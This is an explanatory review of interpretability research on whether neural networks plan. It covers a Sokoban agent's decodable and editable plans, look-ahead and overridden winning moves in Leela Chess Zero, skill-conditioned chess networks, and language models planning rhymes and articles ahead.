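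### An agent with no built-in model of the game

In the levels these studies use, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. The player can't push two boxes at once, and a box on the nearest target may block the only way to another box.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The most studied version has three layers and passes through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a *tick*. The network keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation as it plays.

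Researchers call the DRC agent *model-free* because it was built without a component for predicting how the board will change or a procedure for searching through those predictions. MuZero, a model-based agent, has both. The DRC agent receives only the board and a reward: 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every move. "Model-free" describes only how the network was built and trained, so the network could still learn to predict consequences by itself.

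Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the agent's behaviour. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of new levels like those it had trained on, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four. They also forced it to stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, so that it could keep computing while the board stayed the same. With these *thinking steps*, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged like the board, did not benefit from the extra steps.

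However, Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels by keeping only those that a smaller DRC agent had failed ten times, with its memory wiped before every move. The set therefore probably contains many levels where continuing a computation across moves helps. The 5% benefit from extra time on these levels may be smaller on ordinary ones.

### Reading future moves from the network

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They thought such a network might plan by marking squares, much as a person might draw arrows on a map. So they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never".

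A probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would be accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues instead calculated a score for each answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are right, and R is the share of true cases that it finds. The *macro F1* is the average over the five answers. A probe that always said "never" would score less than 0.2.

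For box pushes, a probe on the second layer scored 0.93, and the same kind of probe on the raw board scored 0.25. For the player's steps, the scores were 0.86 and 0.23. The raw board is a weak baseline because a single square shows only what is standing on it. When the probes received a three-by-three block of squares, the raw-board score for pushes rose to 0.52 and the network score only to 0.95. The network evidently stores information at each square that is not visible in the squares nearby. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on another DRC agent could predict box pushes 50 moves in advance with over 90% accuracy.

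Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a numbered list of moves. Probes for the player's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, which counts against that idea.

### Plans that form and change

Bush and colleagues could watch plans develop by reading the arrows for the whole board at every tick. In one level, the network first planned to push a box along the shortest route, down through a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have reached either the side needed to push it further or another box beyond it. Over the next few ticks, arrows for a longer route replaced the original ones. In another level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then revised the plan to push one of them elsewhere.

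These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such revisions happen. The researchers also changed some levels during play. The network found another route when they put a wall across the planned one, but it sometimes kept its longer plan when they removed a wall to open a shorter route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop looking for improvements.

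A more systematic test used levels with one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. With a corridor of two squares, the network solved at least half the levels without thinking steps. With 14 squares, it needed three thinking steps to solve that many. The push that earns the immediate reward is the same at every length, so the difference suggests that a plan has to extend back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

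### Redirecting the network

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. In 200 of them, the player could take either route to the boxes. In another 200, one box could take either route to its target. The network normally chose the short route. At each square on that route, the researchers changed the stored numbers g to

g′ = g + w,

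where w is the direction that the probe had found for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the first step or push along it. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
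| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked much better than random directions, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. Their success rates also varied greatly among the five sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some sets probably redirected the player most of the time. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it. The result for the box's route in the third layer is therefore the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

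Another experiment, on 200 corridor levels that the network could not solve without thinking steps, bears on whether it evaluates its plans. When the researchers added the direction for the player walking into the corridor, the network often responded by pushing the nearer box out of the way. Adding this direction in the second layer worked very well, but adding the direction for the push itself there did no better than adding random directions. The second layer seems to detect that leaving a box at the entrance conflicts with walking through it. If the network only stored and followed directions, adding the walking direction should not change the push.

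Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to redirect boxes in ordinary hard levels, where a different push may be harmful. Changing the planned push at one square redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously stranding the box. The network's resistance to harmful pushes may be a sign that it evaluates them, but the researchers edited only one square, so the rest of the memory still held the original plan.

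### A plan that grows from both ends

Probes show what a network represents, but not how it computes it. In their 2025 work on *path channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues directly examined the memory of the agent from their earlier study. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares, so it forms a map of the board. For example, some channels are high wherever a box will later move right, and others wherever the player will move up. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of the plan.

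When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier moves, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, it solved 10.5% fewer. Because the two groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the network solved 41.3% fewer levels.

The plan develops through four processes, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short stretches of path next to them.
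2. Other weights, called *plan extension kernels*, copy a high value to the next square. Some extend a path forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these back along a path, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

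This is *bidirectional search*, or something close to it. If a box has to move six squares to the right, a path that grows by one square per tick from each end is complete after three ticks, rather than the six it would take from one end alone. The network can also extend the paths of several boxes at once, because it updates every square at the same time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. In one level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network abandoned that branch for another. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections through which directions suppress each other, two equally good plans stayed active together. After they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it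 had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The kernels encode where a box will be after a push, so they form part of a model of the game. The network therefore predicts consequences, checks paths against obstacles and acts on the paths that remain, which meets the three conditions for planning. It is less clear whether the network searches in the strict sense. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a stored value for each competing plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. In later work, they described local competition between paths and found that a shorter path tends to win because it connects to the target sooner. This means the network can favour shorter paths without comparing their lengths.

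### Fifty checkpoints

Bush and colleagues then asked when these abilities appear. At each of the 50 checkpoints from the first 50 million moves, they measured three things:

- *Readable plan*: the macro F1 of new probes, which they trained and tested on games played by that checkpoint.
- *Refinement*: how much this score rises between the first and last of the 15 ticks in five thinking steps.
- *Thinking-time benefit*: how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solves when it gets five thinking steps.

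The checkpoints were fairly close together for how quickly the agent changed. Guez and colleagues' agent solved 80% of ordinary test levels after 20 million moves. If this agent learned at a similar speed, about 20 checkpoints fall within its fastest period of improvement.

The probe scores rose mostly near the start of training, though after 50 million moves they were still somewhat below the finished agent's. The agent's ability to refine its plans also appeared early, at about the same point as it began to benefit from thinking steps. Checkpoints with low probe scores gained little from these steps, and the agent benefited reliably only once the probes could read its future moves fairly easily.

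A partly readable plan therefore probably came first, with refinement and the thinking-time benefit following at about the same time. But Bush and colleagues plotted the benefit against the other measures instead of against training time, and they did not estimate when each began, so their evidence supports only a rough order.

Even this order may partly reflect how they measured the benefit. A level counts as solved only when all four boxes are on targets. A hypothetical agent that places each box correctly with probability p, independently of the others, would solve p⁴ of the levels. If thinking steps raise p from 0.3 to 0.4, the share of levels solved rises from 0.8% to 2.6%. If they raise p from 0.8 to 0.9, it rises from 41% to 66%. The improvement per box is the same in both cases, but someone counting solved levels would hardly notice the first.

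The count also leaves out levels lost by waiting. An appendix describes it as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps. But standing still can also do harm. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level that their agent solves with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32. If waiting gained 30 levels and lost 30 others, the count would be 30 even though the agent solved no more levels overall. Subtracting the losses would correct this.

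### What happens to the benefit later in training

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) followed another DRC agent for two billion moves. They measured the benefit of thinking steps as the share of levels the agent solved with eight of them minus the share it solved with none. Most of this benefit appeared within 70 million moves, which roughly agrees with Bush and colleagues, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that it stayed level on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

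The agent kept improving over the same period, solving 48% of medium levels after 100 million moves, 67% after 500 million and 77% after two billion. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which made it less likely to act too soon.

A simpler possibility is that extra time had less room to help because the agent was already solving more levels. If extra time always let the agent solve a tenth of the levels it would otherwise fail, the benefit would fall from 5.2 percentage points to 2.3 as the agent's success rate rose from 48% to 77%. Hard levels leave more room for improvement, so this could also explain why the benefit lasted longer on them.

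The agent can also create thinking time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing*, and they have several reasons to think that it serves to gain time:

- Most circles begin within the first five moves of a level, when a mistake is most costly.
- On hard levels, the F1 score of the plan rises by 0.96 percentage points per move during circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them.
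- Six forced thinking steps remove about 75% of early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 moves in 60% or more of levels.

They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still, but the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same. If circling becomes more common during training, forced thinking steps will add less, even if the network relies on extra computation as much as before. Counting the circles at each checkpoint would show whether this helps explain the decline.

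Comparing networks gives another reason not to treat the benefit of thinking steps as a measure of planning. Bush and colleagues trained two other DRC agents for 100 million moves, one with a single layer and nine ticks per move and the other with nine layers and one tick. Five thinking steps let the first solve only 0.8% more medium levels and the second 5.3% more, yet the researchers could read plans in both and use them to redirect the agents. They found similar evidence of planning in a network that has no memory between moves and so cannot use thinking steps.

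### Whether the checkpoints show planning beginning

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent uses the plans their probes decode, because probe scores correlate strongly with the thinking-time benefit. But almost any two abilities that improve during training will be correlated across checkpoints. If one measure grows in proportion to training time t and an unrelated one in proportion to √t, their correlation over 50 equally spaced checkpoints is 0.98. Fifty checkpoints from one run also can't be treated as 50 independent learners.

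The refinement measure helps because it shows that plans improve during the same thinking steps that enable the agent to solve more levels. But refinement and the benefit from those steps could both be rising for a third reason, such as a general improvement in play. A better test would compare changes from one checkpoint to the next, to see whether the benefit jumps when the plan improves sharply. Bush and colleagues followed only one run, so researchers could also train many seeds and check whether runs that form readable plans early also benefit early.

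The probe scores are also hard to interpret, because their labels are the agent's own later moves. A beginner wanders, so its future moves are hard to predict from any information. As the agent improves, its moves become more regular, and a probe could score higher even if the network represented its future no better. Games also become shorter. In the data for the probes, the finished agent took about 36 moves per level, while an agent that never solves a level keeps going until the limit of about 120, so much of a beginner's recorded future may be aimless.

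Training new probes for each checkpoint controls for changes in how the network encodes a plan, but the labels could still become easier to predict over training. Bush and colleagues report scores for probes trained on the raw board only for the finished agent. Adding these scores for the checkpoints would help, although a linear probe on a few squares is too simple to measure how predictable the moves have become. A separate network trained to predict each checkpoint's moves from the whole board would be a stronger comparison.

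Researchers could also keep the labels fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated the shortest solutions to these levels with a standard search program, so researchers could show every checkpoint the same boards and test whether its activations contain the shortest route, whatever moves it then makes. This might reveal a network that represents a good route before it can follow one. It would also penalise a network that planned a different but equally good route, so it is best to use both kinds of label.

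The largest gap in the evidence is whether the network's plans affect its behaviour early in training. Bush and colleagues intervened on the finished agent, so their results show that its plans affect its behaviour after 250 million moves, but not whether they already did after ten million. An early network might represent some future moves as a by-product of its heuristics and only later come to rely on those representations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes give weight to channels that merely accompany the plan as well as to those that drive it, so a rising probe score could come from either.

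Repeating the interventions at each checkpoint would address this directly, but the method would need some changes. An early agent often fails whichever route it takes, so the interventions should be judged by its first few moves, not by whether it solves the level. The right strength of intervention may also change during training. Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe directions by four in the nine-layer agent and in the network without memory.

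Researchers could use the weights to find when the planning machinery forms, without relying on behaviour. At each checkpoint, they could measure the extension kernels, the negative values at obstacles and the connections through which directions compete. Channels may change roles early in training, so researchers would have to identify them again each time. If the kernels formed before the negative values, the network should for a time form plans without evaluating them, drawing paths through walls as the trained network did when Taufeeque and colleagues reversed those values.

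## Look-ahead and heuristics together in a chess network

Editing a Sokoban network's plan often redirects the player, so the plan helps control what the network does. But researchers have found positions where a chess network's look-ahead favours the winning move and the network plays a different one. Finding a planning-like mechanism is therefore not enough to predict behaviour.

The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines it with explicit search. Researchers study the *policy network* alone. It receives a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives every legal move a probability. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Training rewarded it for matching the results of searches from earlier games, whatever method it used.

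### Future moves inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. They count each player's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network is a transformer that stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, it might store information about the third move, the rook's, at h4.

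To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered this network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original. About two-thirds of the way through the network, doing this for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square not directly involved averaged only 0.55.

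The second line of evidence comes from attention heads. One late head, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square, so the network could not use them to compute what the rook would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. It is the study's best evidence that the network evaluates the consequences of future moves.

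Finally, a probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead on hard puzzles. They don't show search, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The reply landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles in the original set. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

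In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Probes could read the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh. L12H12 responded to similar arrangements of landing squares whether they came early or late in a line, so it does not seem tied to the third move. But the head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In three-move puzzles where all the moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect.

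Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. The network therefore seems to use information about both lines, as search would require. But it could be scoring two familiar tactical patterns separately. Cruz accepts that the tests can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

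### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the *logit lens* to examine which move the same network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. Each layer adds its results to the numbers stored for each square. The researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the numbers, and applied the usual final stage that turns them into move probabilities.

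The final stage learned to work with the last layer's output, so its readouts from earlier layers might be meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readouts play chess against one another. Their Elo ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 after all 15. The readouts evidently reflect real chess skill, although the top-ranked move after a middle layer is not necessarily one the network would have chosen.

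In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The finished computation gives that move a probability of only 5.8% and prefers a quiet queen move to c8:

| Layers completed | Queen captures on f1 | Queen moves to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 13 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles". The forgetting happens between layers during a single pass and is not evidence of what the network could do earlier in training.

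They found 8,648 of these puzzles by applying Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty. In each, the correct move was the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been made, so it could at least finish the winning line. The same criteria for difficulty produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Their results imply that the network overrides a correct solution in about 450 of a more ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles.

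About 87% of the 8,648 solutions involve a sacrifice. In 68% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead.

### Whether look-ahead still works in these positions

A correct move can be the network's top choice after an early layer without any look-ahead. In the example, the capture on f1 was already the top choice after the first layer, probably because early layers favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the overridden puzzles.

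The results were similar but somewhat weaker. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still supported the capture, but not enough for the network to choose it.

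Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead had put the correct move in the lead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which the move led just before the last layer and patching had detected look-ahead. Zeroing the one weight removed the move from the lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the head's strongest other weight. When they also zeroed the corresponding weight in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a similar control. Information can take other routes, so 29.9% and 44.4% are minimums for the share of puzzles that depended on look-ahead. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for many of the intermediate solutions, but the test doesn't show how many of the others came from heuristics alone.

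### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's readout favours. They used scores for features such as king safety from an old version of the chess program Stockfish. A layer's preference for a feature is

preference = sum over legal moves of π(m) × Δ(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the readout gives to move m, and Δ(m) is the change in the feature's score after that move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.2 and a quiet move raises it by 0.4. A readout that gives the sacrifice 75% and the quiet move 25% has a preference of −0.05. If the probabilities are reversed, it is 0.25.

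Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers then calculated a direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it from every square just before the last layer. They tuned the strength of the subtraction on the ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles. It recovered 71.7% of the solutions to the overridden puzzles outside that set.

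This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override, but look-ahead may not have found the answer in all of that 71.7%. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve some of them even where look-ahead had not found the answer. In the ordinary set, the intervention solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the overridden ones, perhaps because their correct moves were already ranked closer to the top. It made the network solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

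Training does not seem to have favoured the wrong moves in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They suggest that the network learned from ordinary games to favour safe moves, and does so even in rare positions where it's a mistake.

The solution that the logit lens finds isn't available to every later part of the computation, so it would be too strong to say that the whole network recognises the win and rejects it. In the example, a second output, which estimates who will win, gives Black a 1.4% chance before the capture and 99.8% after it. Sandmann and colleagues explain that this output learned to predict the results of actual play, so it reflects the moves that the network is likely to choose.

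### A mechanism's presence and its control of behaviour

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if its plans influence how it acts. On the overridden puzzles, look-ahead influences the probabilities but does not determine the move, so a test that measures only changes in log odds can overstate how much look-ahead controls the network's choice. In the example, the reduction from 5.8% to 1.0% is a change of 1.79 in log odds, but the network plays another move either way. The same change would take a move from 50% to 14%, which could easily alter the choice. Researchers should therefore also report how often an intervention changes the chosen move, preferably on positions they haven't selected for difficulty.

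This differs from Siegler's overlapping waves, in which a child alternates between strategies from trial to trial. In Leela, look-ahead and the preference for safe play both operate on the same position within one pass and help determine a single set of probabilities. The network also gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, whereas children sometimes switch strategies when a problem is repeated.

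It is also unclear whether the preference for safe play is a strategy. It may only be a late adjustment to scores that look-ahead and many heuristics produced together. The network is more like the transformers that blended several algorithms in each prediction, or the children whose speech and gestures disagreed on the balance task. The children who used an arithmetic shortcut before reporting it are a weaker comparison because the shortcut already controlled their answers.

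Look-ahead and heuristics coexist in a looser sense, and this is well supported because researchers can weaken either one and observe the effect on the move probabilities. They could also measure something closer to how often the network uses each strategy. For a representative set of positions, they could count how often disabling look-ahead changes the move and how often removing the preference for safe play does. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because in some positions the move would depend on both.

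### Changing the skill setting without changing the weights

The balance between mechanisms can also change without any learning. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), the subject is Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and receives a skill rating as part of its input. Litman raised this rating from 700 to 2500 while keeping the weights fixed. At each setting, Litman disabled every attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is

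depth = sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects.

Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 1. The depth is (6 + 6)/4 = 3. If the later head's effect grows to 3, the depth becomes (6 + 18)/6 = 4, although the earlier head's effect has not changed.

Litman found a similar pattern for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by just over half a layer for forks by other pieces.

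A shift to deeper layers does not mean that the network considers a longer line of moves, although Litman compares the shift with the greater planning depth of skilled human players. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers, and checkmates in three shifted no more than checkmates in one when each was compared with the best alternative in the same position. The study shows that an input can redistribute work among existing heads, but it does not show that a higher rating makes the network look further ahead.

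Information can also remain in a network when its play gets worse. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied the earlier Maia-2 on positions where it blunders at low skill settings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 features of the board, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that the network's activations held enough information to choose better moves. It doesn't show that the original network was already working those moves out, because the retraining taught it a new way to use the activations. The probes don't show this either, because they describe the current board, not future moves.

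These results mean that researchers studying training should test every checkpoint with the same inputs. Otherwise, a change in the skill setting could look like a new ability.

### What the same tests across checkpoints could reveal

All these experiments use networks that had finished training. Sandmann and colleagues also found overridden solutions in other Leela networks, but these differ in size and training and are not stages of one run. The order of the layers doesn't show the order of learning either, because a network may rank a capture highest after the first layer and a sacrifice highest after the thirteenth even if it learned both at the same time.

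*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) provides a precedent for adding training time to the analysis. It describes using probes at every layer and throughout training to find when and where a chess network represents concepts that people use. Suitable checkpoints may not be hard to produce. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a training run on limited computing power with checkpoints numbered up to 1,020, though it compares late ones only by playing strength.

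Applying the Leela tests to such a series of checkpoints could distinguish two training histories that would produce similar finished networks. In one, look-ahead might form first and slowly gain influence over which move the network plays. Intervening on look-ahead in early checkpoints would then change the move probabilities but rarely the chosen move, and solutions would be overridden less often as training continued. In the other, the preference for safe play might grow later and reduce the influence of look-ahead, so earlier checkpoints would play some winning moves that the finished network does not.

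The choice of positions could bias this comparison. If researchers test only puzzles that the final checkpoint gets wrong, earlier checkpoints will solve some of them by chance, which could make it look as if the network lost an ability. A fairer test would use puzzles where a network trained from a different seed overrides the solution. Researchers would also have to identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, as with the Sokoban network's channels.

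Researchers could test directly whether control can change while the mechanism stays the same by continuing training from one checkpoint with and without extra positions in which a sacrifice wins. If the extra positions soon removed most overrides while the measures of look-ahead hardly changed, the network would mainly have learned when to rely on a mechanism it already had.

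## Language models that plan words ahead

In a language model, the counterpart of a future chess move is a future word. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most of its training is predicting the next token. It could still represent a later word in advance and choose the words in between to lead up to it.

### A rhyme that shapes its line

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that prompted much of this research. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although the model could have left finding a rhyme until the last word.

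When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the end, because "like a" suits a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers could also add activations for "green", which made the model end its line with that word even though it didn't rhyme.

This is good evidence that a future word can influence the words before it. Two candidate words were active at once, which resembles a comparison of alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show that the model evaluated them. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from a few examples and one model whose weights are not public. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

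### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must contain a representation of a future word or concept that does both of the following:

- *Forward planning*: it causes the model to produce that word later.
- *Backward planning*: it causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

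In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. If a representation of "accountant" causes it to choose "an" and later write "accountant", the model meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and later write "Austin" for that reason. This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

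Neither condition requires the model to evaluate the planned word or compare it with others. A model that meets both uses look-ahead, but it may not plan in the stricter sense that researchers applied to the Sokoban network.

Some earlier studies counted a future word as planned if a probe could predict it from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs only the previous number, yet a probe could predict many of its future outputs. They also asked models to add a sentence introducing a new animal to a story. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from activations at the end of the request. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a request that had led to a different animal, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The models may have held the information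 at other positions too, but relying on the probe alone would clearly have overestimated how much this position mattered.

Probes can also read a future word from a model's activations because the same information helps predict several words in a row. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined this in the language model Gemma 2 in their paper *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Probes for words up to five tokens ahead relied more on information that affected the next token than on information that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that this look-ahead is largely a by-product of predicting the next token.

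### "An accountant" in five sizes of model

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often stands for a recognisable concept, such as accounting.

The main test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so the "an" descriptions were more informative.

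| Size (billions of weights) | Writes "an" where needed | Features for the planned word on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 | Sometimes | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

The researchers switched these features off on problems that a model had got right, and amplified them fivefold on problems it had got wrong. On "an" problems, switching the features off made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Amplifying random features didn't help. Both changes also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which Hanna and Ameisen describe as having nascent planning mechanisms. These models could use a planned word, but often failed to activate it strongly enough.

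Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model had just learned "an accountant" as a fixed phrase. They froze all features except those for the planned word, so that it could affect the output only directly. The planned word's effects became much weaker, so much of its influence must normally pass through other features, such as one that promotes "an".

A second task makes the fixed-phrase explanation even less plausible. The models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer is "is 1". The smallest models always or nearly always wrote "are". Yet when the researchers supplied the verb, these models gave the right number after either one, even in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

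Success on one task did not guarantee success on another. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose the feminine "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and planning features were scarce. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks.

### Rhymes with little preparation

The 14-billion-parameter model completed couplets with a rhyme about 60% of the time, but it rarely prepared for the rhyme. Features for the rhyme's sound were active at the end of the first line. As the second line neared its end, other features directed attention back to that point and brought the information about the sound forward.

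To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened these sound features and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. Next, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without this change, and had the models finish each line while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. The models did about equally well on both sets of lines, although the changed lines should have been easier to finish with the new rhyme if they had led up to it.

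There were a few exceptions. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes produced suitable phrases, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

Maar and colleagues concluded instead that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights. They tested 23 open models. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one ending and first lines with the other, then added this difference to the model's activations at one position. With this change, the models usually produced the new rhyme in the second line about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

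They also removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. For lines written under the intervention, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

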